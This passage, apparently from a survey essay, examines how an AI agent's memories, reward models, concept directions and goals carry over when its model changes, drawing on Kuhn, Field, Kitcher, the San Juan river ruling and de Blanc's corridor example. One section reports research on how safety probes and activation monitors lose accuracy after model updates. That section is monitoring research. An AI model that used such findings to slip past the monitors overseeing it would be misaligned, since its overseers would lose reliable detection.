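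*Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect of the reader. Seven commercial models wrote notes for questions that require several facts, and each model answered from every model's notes. Yang and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On two sets of questions, models scored 13.7 and 25.9 points higher with their own notes than with other models' notes. After two small trained networks rewrote the notes, one for the writer and one for the reader, the gap disappeared and average scores roughly doubled.

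This seems to conflict with the results of Goyal and Ray, who gained nothing by changing the style. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues' rewriting can also add information. In one of their examples, the original note lists a film director's year of birth as missing, and the rewritten note supplies it from the retrieved documents. In the seven-model test, however, the rewriting networks apparently had only the notes, so added information can't explain the doubling there. That test used only 34 questions from each set.

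Yang and colleagues also gave models several rewordings of the same memory, and the answers disagreed on 21% to 71% of questions, depending on the set. Their automatic check accepted rewordings that kept as few as a quarter of the key terms, so some of the disagreement may come from missing facts rather than from the wording.

Other studies also give mixed results. Coding agents in *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) did better with another model's memories than with none, and best with their own. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), a small model gained a little over one point from other models' memories, while larger models gained nothing or lost slightly. *MemCollab* (2026) found that copying memories directly between models can lower performance, and attributes this to memories mixing useful knowledge with the habits of the model that wrote them.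 Developers can't predict from these results whether old memories will help or harm a particular new model, so they have to test the two together.

### Summaries of summaries

An agent that runs for months may summarise its memory many times. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) tested the effect on a model that read a long document in pieces and had to remember twelve facts scattered through it. One version repeatedly replaced its working memory with a summary and lost about half the facts. The other kept every piece in an archive and looked up the relevant one when asked. Its recall stayed near 95% however often it condensed its working memory. According to *AgentMemBench* (2026), shortening summaries degrades numbers and dates most.

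*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) tested the usual argument for summaries, that a long transcript crowds out other useful material, by padding every version of the input to the same length with irrelevant text. Where the memory was relevant to the task, the raw version improved the score by 0.35 over having no memory (95% interval 0.23 to 0.49), compared with 0.04 for a summary and 0.01 for structured notes. However, the raw memory averaged 9,228 tokens and the summary 323, so the test compares the full text with a very heavily compressed summary.

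*MEMOIR* (2026), by contrast, reports that summarising an entire store cut it from 163,680 tokens to 31,688 and raised the share of relevant entries among the top five search results from 59% to 75%. But the scoring gave each summary the identifiers of all its source entries, so a summary could count as relevant even if it had dropped the fact being searched for. Summaries may well be easier to find than scattered remarks, in which case an agent could search the summaries and then read the original text.

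### Preferences in a reward model

An agent's preferences can also be in the numerical parameters of a network, where nobody can read them as sentences. A *reward model* is a network trained to predict human judgements. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes how developers build one from a language model, by replacing the part that outputs words with a part that outputs a score. People compare pairs of answers, and the network learns scores $r$ that predict their choices. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers answer $Y$ to answer $Y'$ for prompt $X$ is

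$$P(Y\succ Y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(X,Y)-r(X,Y'))}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Developers then train a language model to write answers with high scores.

This training changes the language model's answers, so the reward model has to score texts less and less like the ones people judged. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from the region where the reward model is accurate. Its own method periodically retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, reweighted to match the language model's current answers.

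A reward model can't correct itself well without new information. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), retraining only the scoring part on the original reward model's labels helped little, while adding information from the language model under training helped more. Retraining on those labels alone resembles Goyal and Ray's attempts to repair notes using only the notes. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) makes new training pairs from the language model's answers before and after an update, but training the reward model on those pairs alone made it slightly worse.

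All three studies keep the same task and change the answers, so they don't show whether a reward model's standard for a "helpful" answer stays the same when developers rebuild it on a new language model. Direct evidence on that is thin. Developers who kept the human comparisons can train a new reward model from them, just as they can re-encode documents for a search index. But a comparison records only which answer someone chose, not why. If people often chose short answers over padded ones, the data don't determine whether they disliked length or padding. Two reward models could fit the data equally well and still score the contract review differently.

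### Directions that stand for concepts

While a language model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Researchers can often find a *concept direction*, a pattern in those numbers that stands for an idea such as truth or refusal. A simple method is to subtract the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. If $h$ is a hidden state and $w$ is a concept direction, a *probe* computes $w^\top h$ to detect the concept. *Steering* adds a multiple of $w$ to $h$ to push the model towards the concept.

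Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The truthfulness direction hardly changed, and the raw model's version could still steer the assistant. The refusal direction did change, and the raw model's version had little effect in the assistant, although the assistant's version worked in the raw model. This makes sense if most of the refusal behaviour develops during assistant training, since the raw model would then have a less developed concept of refusal.

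Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes that detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan trained the probes on two assistants, then changed the assistants in twelve ways without retraining the probes. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random example of the concept higher than a random counterexample. Storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases, while further training did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Across all the changes, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for private-information probes and 8% for refusal probes.

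The stability of the refusal probes is consistent with Du and colleagues' findings. Duan started with assistants that already refused harmful requests, and measured how well the probes detected such requests, not how well a direction could steer a model. Duan also found that new probes trained on the changed models recovered most of the lost accuracy. The models still distinguished private from ordinary information, but along a different direction.

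After a model update, a probe that still ranks examples correctly can fail in use because its scores have shifted. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied probes that flag a prompt when its score reaches a fixed threshold, and found that safety training moved this operating point more than an equal amount of general training. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) makes probes less dependent on a particular model by describing each hidden state in relation to those of a fixed set of example texts. These texts serve as a common reference because both the old and new models can process them.

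To move a direction into a different model, researchers need a map between the two models' hidden states. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran ordinary text through a small and a larger model of the same family and fitted a map in each direction:

$$h_B\approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A+b,\qquad h_A\approx M_{B\to A}\,h_B+b'.$$

Steering and probing need different maps. Adding $\delta$ to $h_A$ changes the mapped state by $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$, so a steering direction moves forward with the first map. A probe has to score the states of model B, and substituting the second equation into $w^\top h_A$ gives

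$$w^\top h_A\approx (M_{B\to A}^\top w)^\top h_B+\text{constant}.$$

A probe trained on a model with 70 million parameters worked about as well on a model with 160 million as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Steering was less reliable. Chen and colleagues transferred directions that make a model respond in another language. These worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for common languages. Directions for grammar and text structure generally transferred well, while directions for particular meanings tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

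Mapping the small model's states to the larger model and back raised the error in predicting the next word by less than 1%. Mapping the larger model's states to the small model and back raised it by between 1.4% and 13%, depending on the pair. The larger model could represent nearly everything in the small one, but the small model had no counterpart for some of the larger model's distinctions.

Models from different families are a harder test. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment among Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance accuracy of probes trained in the target model. Transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds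 Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Part of the loss may come from the maps between models, which fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than the neutral texts used to build them.

### Lost, or applied to different things

A preference combines a way of sorting options into categories with a ranking of those categories. If $c(x)$ is the category of option $x$ and $r$ scores the categories, the agent's utility function is $U(x)=r(c(x))$. A change of model can alter $c$, $r$, or both. If $r$ changes, the agent wants different things. If only $c$ changes, the agent ranks the categories as before but sorts options into them differently.

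Choices alone often can't show whether a model's preference or its categories have changed, so a test has to examine each separately. Suppose a developer has 100 old answers with the user's reactions. The old model classed 40 of them as short, and the user was happy with all 40. The developer asks the new model which answers are short, then has it choose between pairs of correctly labelled answers. If it classes 65 as short but nearly always chooses the one labelled "short", it has kept the preference but broadened the category. If it classes the same 40 as short but chooses between the labelled pairs at random, it has lost the preference.

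Retraining a probe on old labelled examples tests whether the network still contains the old distinction. If the new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the network now represents the distinction along a different direction. If both fail, the distinction may be gone or may have taken a form that no single direction captures. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) separates these last two cases by comparing a linear readout with a nonlinear one. When only the nonlinear readout detects the concept, the model contains it but ordinary steering has no effect.

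A successful probe doesn't show that the concept influences what the model does. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the direction that best detected truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the direction given by the simple difference between averages. Chao and colleagues similarly found that models that correctly identified an outdated memory often acted on it anyway. A developer therefore has to test recognition and action separately, on the same cases.

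None of these studies ran both halves of the test on a stored human preference. Goyal and Ray asked for random codes, Chao and colleagues asked about changed circumstances, and most of the work on directions concerns detecting or producing a concept rather than ranking outcomes. The test also needs old cases that include the user's reactions. A developer who has only the note "user prefers short answers" can check whether the new model writes short answers, but not whether they are the ones the user wanted.

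## What do old records and promises refer to once their terms have changed?

An AI model that inherits the note "user prefers short answers" may misunderstand what "short" meant to the model that wrote it. Historians have the same difficulty with old scientific texts, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about whether translation can overcome it. Lawyers face a similar problem with promises, because people keep relying on treaties and bequests long after the words in them have changed meaning.

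### Words without a translation

Some passages in Aristotle's physics look absurd to modern readers. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Thomas Kuhn traced this partly to a misreading of the word translated as "motion," which covered every change with two end points, not only a change of place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives a simpler example, the word "planet." In Ptolemy's astronomy the Sun was a planet and the Earth was not, and Copernicus reversed both classifications.

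Kuhn called such pairs of theories *incommensurable*, a term from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square have no common measure. He meant that no single language can express both theories in full. This rules out the ideal translation map, which would replace each old expression with a new one and keep every true statement true. A historian can still understand the old theory by learning its vocabulary as a second language, and people can still compare the two theories.

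Kuhn objected to adding old terms to a new vocabulary because two terms for kinds of thing can't overlap unless one kind contains the other, as "animal" contains "dog". Ptolemy's "planet" includes Mars and the Sun but not the Earth, so it only partly overlaps with the modern kinds "planet" and "star". Anyone who used both senses of "planet" in one argument would expect the Sun to behave like a planet and like a star. Kuhn accepted that historians can add old terms if they keep them separate from the new ones and everyone knows which set is in use.

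Scientific terms are also learned in groups. Kuhn described two ways for students of Newton's physics to learn "mass". Some learn it through the second law, as the ratio of force to acceleration, and later learn the law of gravity as a discovery about masses. Others learn it through the law of gravity, and for them the second law is the discovery. Both kinds of student then apply the word to the same objects and agree on every measurement. But suppose astronomers find an orbit that fits neither law. The students who learned mass through acceleration can consider changing the law of gravity, but changing the second law would change what they mean by "mass". The reverse is true for the other students. Two agents can therefore agree on every past use of a term and still disagree about how to extend it.

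### The same gold all along

The best-known reply to Kuhn is that a word can keep its reference while the theory around it changes. On the *causal theory of reference*, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, people attach a name to some samples, and the name then refers to anything of the same kind, even if everyone is wrong about what that kind is. "Gold" referred to the element with atomic number 79 long before anyone had heard of atomic numbers. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, "XYZ". In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart, but on Putnam's view "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet.

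According to McDowell (2025), philosophers usually assume that such theories rule out incommensurability. If they are right, a record-keeper needs the old samples more than the old definitions. The diamond-making agent relied on the same idea when it let "carbon" refer to atoms with six protons.

Kuhn accepted all or nearly all of this account for gold, but thought gold was a special case. For a chemist in 1750, being liquid was part of what made something water, whereas H₂O can also be ice or steam. Suppose someone wrote "there is no water in the pipe" in the winter of 1750, about a pipe blocked with ice. The note was true as its writer meant it, but it becomes false if "water" means H₂O. A modern chemist can repair the translation by writing "liquid H₂O", but that uses two properties, and then someone has to decide which properties count, for example whether heavy water, made with a heavier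 form of hydrogen, is really water. Examining the samples in the jar can't settle which similarities to them matter. Kuhn also doubted the story about XYZ, since a substance with such a large molecule wouldn't evaporate as water does. He thought visitors who found it should report an error in chemistry rather than a fact about the word "water".

### One word for two quantities

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field took up a case where the old term has two good candidates. Relativity has two quantities where Newton had one. A body's *rest mass* $m_0$ is the same at every speed. Its *relativistic mass* grows with its speed $v$:

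$$m=\gamma m_0,\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Newtonian physics holds that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and also that its mass doesn't depend on its speed. Take a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram moving at $0.6c$, so that $\gamma=1.25$. Its momentum is 0.75 in units of kilograms times $c$. Relativistic mass gives the right answer, $1.25\times0.6=0.75$, but it changes with speed. Rest mass stays at 1 kilogram, but it gives 0.6.

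So each quantity fits one of the Newtonian beliefs and breaks the other. Nothing in the Newtonians' practice favoured either, because the difference between the two quantities was far too small to notice. Even for Mercury, the fastest planet, it is about one part in 80 million. If "mass" referred to nothing, centuries of sound measurements would also be about nothing. Field concluded that the word *partially denoted* both quantities. On his account, an old sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

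| Newtonian sentence | Read as rest mass | Read as relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth | True | True | True |
| A body's mass does not change as it speeds up | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| The last two sentences, joined by "and" | False | False | False |

The last row is the most instructive because neither law is false on its own, but no single quantity obeys both. Translating each law separately, choosing whichever reading makes it true, would hide the fact that Newton's theory was wrong.

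eBird's "Eurasian/Hudsonian Whimbrel" also has two candidates, but there the observer saw one bird of one species, and a photograph may show which. No letter or notebook of Newton's could show which mass he meant, since he had no idea that there were two. Evidence can still settle a single measurement. If a physicist calculated a particle's mass from its speed and from how far a magnetic field bent its path, using the Newtonian formula for momentum, the result is the relativistic mass. A record that includes the method can therefore be more definite than the word in it.

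Some philosophers deny that "mass" ever had two candidate referents. Rivadulla Ardnés (2004), in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory*, argued that in special relativity a body's mass has the same value however fast it moves, so "mass" kept its reference. Physicists' usage supports this. Vargas (2022), in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*, observed that rest mass seems to have replaced relativistic mass in physics. But relativistic mass is still a quantity, whether or not physicists use the name. It is a body's total energy divided by $c^2$, and it still gives the right momentum in Newton's formula, which is all that Field's argument requires. Delhôtel, in *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability*, held that the concept of mass alone isn't enough to decide whether the two theories are incommensurable.

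### Phlogiston, one use at a time

Field gave every use of "mass" the same two candidate referents. Other terms seem to refer to something in some sentences and to nothing in others. Many eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. Joseph Priestley produced oxygen and found that candles burned unusually well in it, but he thought it was air without its phlogiston and named it "dephlogisticated air".

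Philip Kitcher's solution was to let a term's reference vary from one use to the next. When Priestley reported how long a mouse lived in dephlogisticated air, he was talking about the gas in his vessel, so he referred to oxygen and what he said could be true. When he meant "whatever remains once the phlogiston has left the air", he referred to nothing. Kitcher (1982) made this part of a general account of conceptual change, in which a term's "reference potential" is the range of ways its users can fix what it refers to.

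It can be hard to tell what a particular use of an old term refers to. Consider the sentence "dephlogisticated air feeds a flame so well because it can take up more phlogiston". It is about the gas in the vessel, but it explains the gas's behavior with the mistaken theory, and the single occurrence of the name is tied to both. A translator can't just choose whichever reading makes a sentence true, because that would erase Priestley's mistakes. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, put less weight on reference and argued that phlogiston theory described some of the world's causal structure correctly, whatever its terms referred to. For example, its supporters held that burning and rusting are the same kind of process, and a modern chemist can keep that claim without deciding what "phlogiston" meant.

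If Kitcher is right, a table that gives each old term one new equivalent cannot translate Priestley's notebooks, just as it could not translate every old diagnosis code. Someone has to look at each sentence, and it helps to know what Priestley was working with when he wrote it.

### What a promise contains

Researchers who design systems of interacting software agents commonly write a commitment in four parts:

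$$C(x,y,p,q).$$

In a promise, the debtor $x$ owes the creditor $y$ the result $q$ if the condition $p$ is met. For instance, a travel assistant promises a passenger a message if her flight is delayed. A change of concepts usually doesn't affect who the two parties are, but it can change what $p$ and $q$ mean, because the assistant stores them as descriptions in its own vocabulary. Suppose its flight data define "delayed" as leaving the gate more than 15 minutes late, and a new version defines it as arriving more than 15 minutes late. A flight that leaves 40 minutes late and makes up the time in the air meets the old condition but not the new one. The result can also change if "message" once meant a text to her phone and now means an entry in an app she never opens.

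More careful definitions would help, but they can't remove the problem. No definition of an ordinary term covers every case that might turn up, and the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this *open texture*. Even if chemists define gold by exact tests, they would still have to decide what to call a metal that passed them all but gave off a new kind of radiation. H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who wrote the rule never weighed quiet against that kind of play, so a judge has to do so for the first time. Kuhn's example was an egg-laying animal that suckles its young. Zoologists can call it a mammal, "but to be a mammal is not what it was before".

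### Who may sail on the San Juan

A treaty of 1858 gave Nicaragua the whole San Juan River and fixed the border on the Costa Rican bank along its lower course. In return, Costa Rica received a perpetual right of free navigation there "con objetos de comercio". By the 1990s Costa Rican boats were carrying tourists, and Nicaragua was charging fees for the passengers. Costa Rica sued in 2005, and the International Court of Justice decided the case in *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009). The two countries disagreed about both the condition "con objetos de comercio" and what "free" navigation included. The judges ruled nine to five that "free" navigation did not leave Nicaragua able to demand visas from people on the boats.

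*Objetos* can mean articles or purposes. Nicaragua read the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would have limited the right to cargo, and Costa Rica read it as "for the purposes of commerce". Old documents settled the question in favor of Costa Rica's reading. The clause continues "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", which makes sense after "commerce" but not after "articles". An unratified treaty of 1857 had used a different phrase, "artículos de comercio", for goods. In 1887 both governments had submitted English translations that said "for the purposes of commerce".

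Documents could not settle what *comercio* meant in the same way, because the parties also disagreed about whether its nineteenth-century meaning should still govern. Nicaragua argued that the word then meant trade in goods. Costa Rica cited an old dictionary's second sense, dealings between peoples, which would have covered almost any boat. The Court rejected both readings. It reasoned that governments that used a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration must have known its meaning might change, and should be presumed to have accepted this. On this view, using today's meaning respects what the governments intended in 1858. Commerce today includes carrying people for money, so paying passengers, including tourists, had the right to travel. Bjorge (2011), in *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights*, pointed out that lawyers had associated this method mainly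 with human rights treaties.

Two judges accepted the result but objected to the reasoning. Skotnikov (2009), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Skotnikov*, saw no evidence that either government had meant the word's meaning to evolve. He thought Nicaragua was unlikely to have granted a right that could expand at Nicaragua's expense, and noted that a right can be permanent without its content changing. But Costa Rican tour boats had used the river for at least ten years without protest from Nicaragua, and the two countries' tourism ministers had signed an agreement about them in 1994. Skotnikov took this conduct as an agreement on what the treaty now meant.

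*Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume* (2009) lists earlier cases on both sides. In 1952 the same Court gave "dispute", in a treaty of 1836, its original meaning, and in 1978 it gave "territorial status" its current one. Guillaume, whom Nicaragua had appointed, questioned the Court's presumption but also doubted Nicaragua's account of the history. Boatmen were already carrying paying emigrants towards California in the mid-nineteenth century, so the drafters of the treaty before the Court probably had passengers in mind. The tourists' case is stronger because three separate arguments support it.

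Families on the Costa Rican bank also used the river to take children to school and to reach a doctor, and nobody paid for these trips. The Court held that the trips were not commerce in any acceptable sense, so it looked at the purpose of the treaty as a whole. People already lived along the bank in 1858, and travel inland was very difficult. The Court reasoned that the drafters could not have intended to cut these people off from the river when they drew the border at the water's edge. By thirteen votes to one, it inferred a limited right to make such trips.

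The table compares three rules for reading the promise. It takes the original meaning to be trade in goods, as Nicaragua and Skotnikov did.

| Boat | Original meaning | Present meaning | Original purpose, as the Court inferred it | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries paying tourists | No | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Takes children to school, unpaid | No | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Carries out police patrols | No | No | No | Not allowed |

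The Court used present meaning to interpret the word and original purpose to decide what the word left open, so no single rule gives all its answers. Guillaume cast the only vote against allowing the school trips. He sympathised with the roughly 450 people affected, but he found no basis for their right in a treaty that granted navigation only for commerce. He thought the two governments had, at most, a duty to negotiate. His objection applies to any rule based on purpose, because almost any promise has a purpose broad enough to support duties that its maker never accepted.

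### When only the purpose is left

Sometimes the words are still clear, but what they refer to no longer exists. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to build public feeling against slavery and to help fugitive slaves. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, while his will was still before the courts. The will's words meant the same thing as when he wrote them, but following them no longer gave the trustees anything useful to do.

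Courts in England and America handle such gifts under the *cy-près* doctrine, from the Norman French for "as near". If a charitable purpose becomes impossible or impracticable, a judge may redirect the money to a closely related one. Traditionally, the judge must first find that the donor had a general charitable intention. If the donor wanted to fund only the original project, the gift fails, and the money usually goes back to the estate. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the Massachusetts court applied the first fund to educating people freed from slavery and the second to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped slavery.

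The doctrine allows this much freedom partly because the donor is dead. Nobody can ask Jackson what he would have wanted, and no particular person had bargained for the exact use he named. Someone who makes a promise to a living person who relies on it has less excuse for substituting the next best thing.

### What the other party could expect

English and American courts generally read a contract's words as a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have understood them. The passenger never saw either of the assistant's definitions. She heard "delayed" and would naturally have expected a message about a late departure, since that affects when she leaves for the airport. So the assistant still owes her that message under the new definition. She could also reasonably expect to hear about a cancellation, even though a cancelled flight neither leaves nor arrives late.

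The Court's treatment of *comercio* is only a limited model for AI agents. That word changed in a language both countries speak, and Nicaragua could see the tour boats arrive and object to them. When an agent revises its concepts alone, the person it made a promise to can't see the change. If the new meaning applied, the agent could shrink its obligations by learning a new definition. The other party should not be able to enlarge those obligations that way either, which was Skotnikov's concern on Nicaragua's behalf. The case for using a later meaning is good only when both parties share the change or have accepted it by their conduct.

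To apply any of this, an agent needs more than the four parts of $C(x,y,p,q)$ in its own terms. The judges in the river case had an earlier treaty, two translations, old dictionaries and a decade of tour boat traffic. The assistant's equivalent would be the conversation in which it made the promise and a history of which delays it reported and whether the passenger complained. Unlike the judges, who could not ask the people who wrote the 1858 treaty, the assistant can also ask her before the flight.

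## Can a goal be translated by matching the old world-model to the new one?

Unlike the travel assistant, which can ask its passenger what she expected, an agent with an old goal may have nobody to ask. De Blanc's 2011 paper, which Pärnpuu credits with first defining the problem, proposes that the agent translate the goal using only its old and new world-models. The agent finds which new states behave like which old ones, then uses those matches to restate the goal in terms of the new model. Programmers could also write a utility function for one model they understand and translate it in advance into every model the agent might later adopt. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped it would prompt better ones.

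### An agent in a corridor

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end.

The agent's model is a *finite-state model* with a fixed list of hidden states, here the cells, which the agent doesn't observe directly. For each action $x$ there is a transition matrix $T^x$, whose column $j$ gives the probabilities of the next state after action $x$ in state $j$. A single output matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. For the four-cell corridor, the matrices $T_0^L$ (move left), $T_0^R$ (move right) and $A_0$ contain only zeros and ones because the model is deterministic. The table shows what they encode.

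| Cell | After a move left | After a move right | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | Second | Left end |
| Second | First | Third | Neither |
| Third | Second | Fourth | Neither |
| Fourth | Third | Fourth | Right end |

For example, the first column of $T_0^R$ has its 1 in the second row because moving right from the first cell leads to the second. The three rows of $A_0$ stand for "left end", "neither" and "right end".

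The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. It could find this out by walking left from the right end. After three moves, the old model predicts the left wall, but the sensor still shows "neither". The new model has the same kinds of matrices, $T_1^x$ and $A_1$, for five cells.

### What makes a good match

To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. If the row vector $U$ lists the values of the old states, the new values are $U\phi$, so each new state's value is the average of the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities.

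De Blanc sets three requirements for $\phi$. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from those names, $\phi$ should be the one-to-one correspondence between them. If the models are nearly identical, $\phi$ should be close to such a correspondence. The last requirement is the useful one because two good models of the same reality should resemble each other.

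A near-correspondence should let each model simulate the other, which computer scientists call *bisimulation*. The forum post *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* illustrates the underlying test, which is whether a summary contains enough information to predict its own future values. In its example, someone draws blue and red balls from an urn and tracks only the number of blue balls times the number of red ones. A product of four could mean four blue and one red, or two of each. Another blue ball makes the product five in the first case and six in the second, so the current product isn't enough to predict the next one.

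Simulation also needs a map from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, but it need not be a true inverse, so $\psi$ is a safer name. To use the old model to predict a move in the new one, the agent translates its state with $\phi$, applies the old transition matrix, and translates the result back with $\psi$. So $\psi T_0^x\phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$, and $\phi T_1^x\psi$ should be close to $T_0^x$. The models' sensor predictions should agree too.

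De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$ it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

and for two matrices de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps minimises

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\|\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\|A_1\psi).$$

The paper's printed formula has $\psi A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\psi$ in the sensor terms. That must be a mistake, because in the corridor it would multiply a $5\times4$ matrix by a $3\times4$ one. The version above follows the paper's prose, in which $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$ and $A_1\psi$ close to $A_0$.

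### The fifth cell

De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making changes that lowered the total. In the best result of ten runs, $\phi$ matches the two new ends to the old ends, and the new second and fourth cells to the old second and third. It divides the middle cell almost equally between the old second cell (0.503) and the old third (0.496). The reverse map $\psi$ is less tidy:

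| Old cell | New cells under $\psi$, with probabilities |
|---|---|
| First | First (1) |
| Second | Second (0.715), third (0.270), first (0.014) |
| Third | Fourth (0.715), third (0.283), first (0.001) |
| Fourth | Fifth (1) |

The goal "stand at the right end" is $U=(0,0,0,1)$, and $U\phi=(0,0,0,0,1)$, so the agent should walk to the new right end, as most people would expect. This case is easy because the sensor shows "right end" in only one cell of each model. A graded goal, "the further right the better", also translates sensibly. Its values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

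Now suppose the goal was to stand in the second cell. The new values are $(0,1,0.503,0,0)$, so the middle cell gets about half the value of the second. This happens because "second cell" had two descriptions that used to agree, "one step from the left end" and "two steps from the right end". In the longer corridor, the first description fits the second cell and the other fits the third. The new second cell is most like the old one, so it keeps its full value, and the middle cell gains some because each new cell has to correspond to something. An even bet between the descriptions would instead give each cell a value of 0.5. We could only tell which cell is right by knowing the programmer's reason for the goal. For example, if the reason was a charging socket beside the left wall, the middle cell should be worth nothing.

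The choice of divergence also affects the result. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that de Blanc hadn't explained why the measure should treat $p$ and $q$ differently. The corridor shows the effect of this asymmetry. A move left from the new fourth cell leads to the third. Going through the old model, the agent translates the fourth cell to the old third, moves left to the old second, and translates back, which gives the correct cell a probability of only 0.270. The penalty is $-\ln 0.270$, or about 1.31. If $\psi$ had ruled that cell out, the penalty would have been infinite, so to keep the penalty finite, the map must give some probability to every outcome the new model allows.

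Swapping $p$ and $q$ would be worse because every map between these two models would get the same infinite score. Any hedging about a certain outcome would make the score infinite, and no map can avoid this, since a product that passes through $T_0^R$ has rank at most 3 and so can't equal $T_1^R$, which has rank 4. This supports de Blanc's order of $p$ and $q$, though other measures might still give a different compromise.

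### Goals and memories travel in opposite directions

To apply the old utility function to a new state, the agent must first convert that state into old terms, so translating a goal requires $\phi$, the map from new to old. A memory is a state, or a distribution over states, so translating it requires $\psi$, the map from old to new. The same reversal appears when a database pulls a table back along a translation of its schema.

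For $\phi$ alone, the two directions fit together exactly. *The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning* (2018) shows that pushing a distribution forward through a probabilistic map and then evaluating it gives the same expected value as pulling the evaluation back first:

$$U(\phi q)=(U\phi)q.$$

Suppose the agent wants to be in the old second cell and is equally likely to be in the new second or third cell. Both calculations give an expected value of about 0.75.

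Under $\psi$, the memory "I was in the second cell" becomes about 71% second cell, 27% third and 1% first. The 1% is an error, since the sensor would have shown "left end" in the first cell. It remains because the search did not quite reach the minimum. With $\phi$ fixed, the corrected formula is lowest at about 71% for the second cell, 29% for the third and zero for the first.

These percentages are not quite what the agent should believe, either. Bayes' rule can reverse $\phi$, but it needs a prior $\pi$, which says how likely the agent was to be in each new cell before it consulted the memory. In the notation used here, the formula in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) is

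$$P(\text{new }j\mid\text{old }i)=\frac{\phi_{ij}\,\pi_j}{\sum_k\phi_{ik}\,\pi_k}.$$

With an even prior, "second cell" becomes 67% second and 33% third. If the agent had spent three times as long in the third cell as in the second, the split would be 40% second and 60% third. De Blanc's $\psi$ uses no prior, because it is meant to help one model simulate the other. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) treats the prior as part of reversing any such map, so an agent that keeps only $\phi$ can translate its goals but not its memories.

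An agent that kept a log of its moves and readings could do better than any of these figures. It was in the new second cell if it saw the left wall and then moved right once, and in the new third cell if it saw the right wall and then moved left twice. Under the old model it would have recorded both positions as "second cell".

Translating a memory into the other model and back also loses information. A memory of the old model's second cell comes back as the second cell 85% of the time, but a memory of the new model's middle cell comes back as the middle cell only 28% of the time. De Blanc nevertheless describes the round trips in both directions as close to perfect.

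### Cells that all look alike

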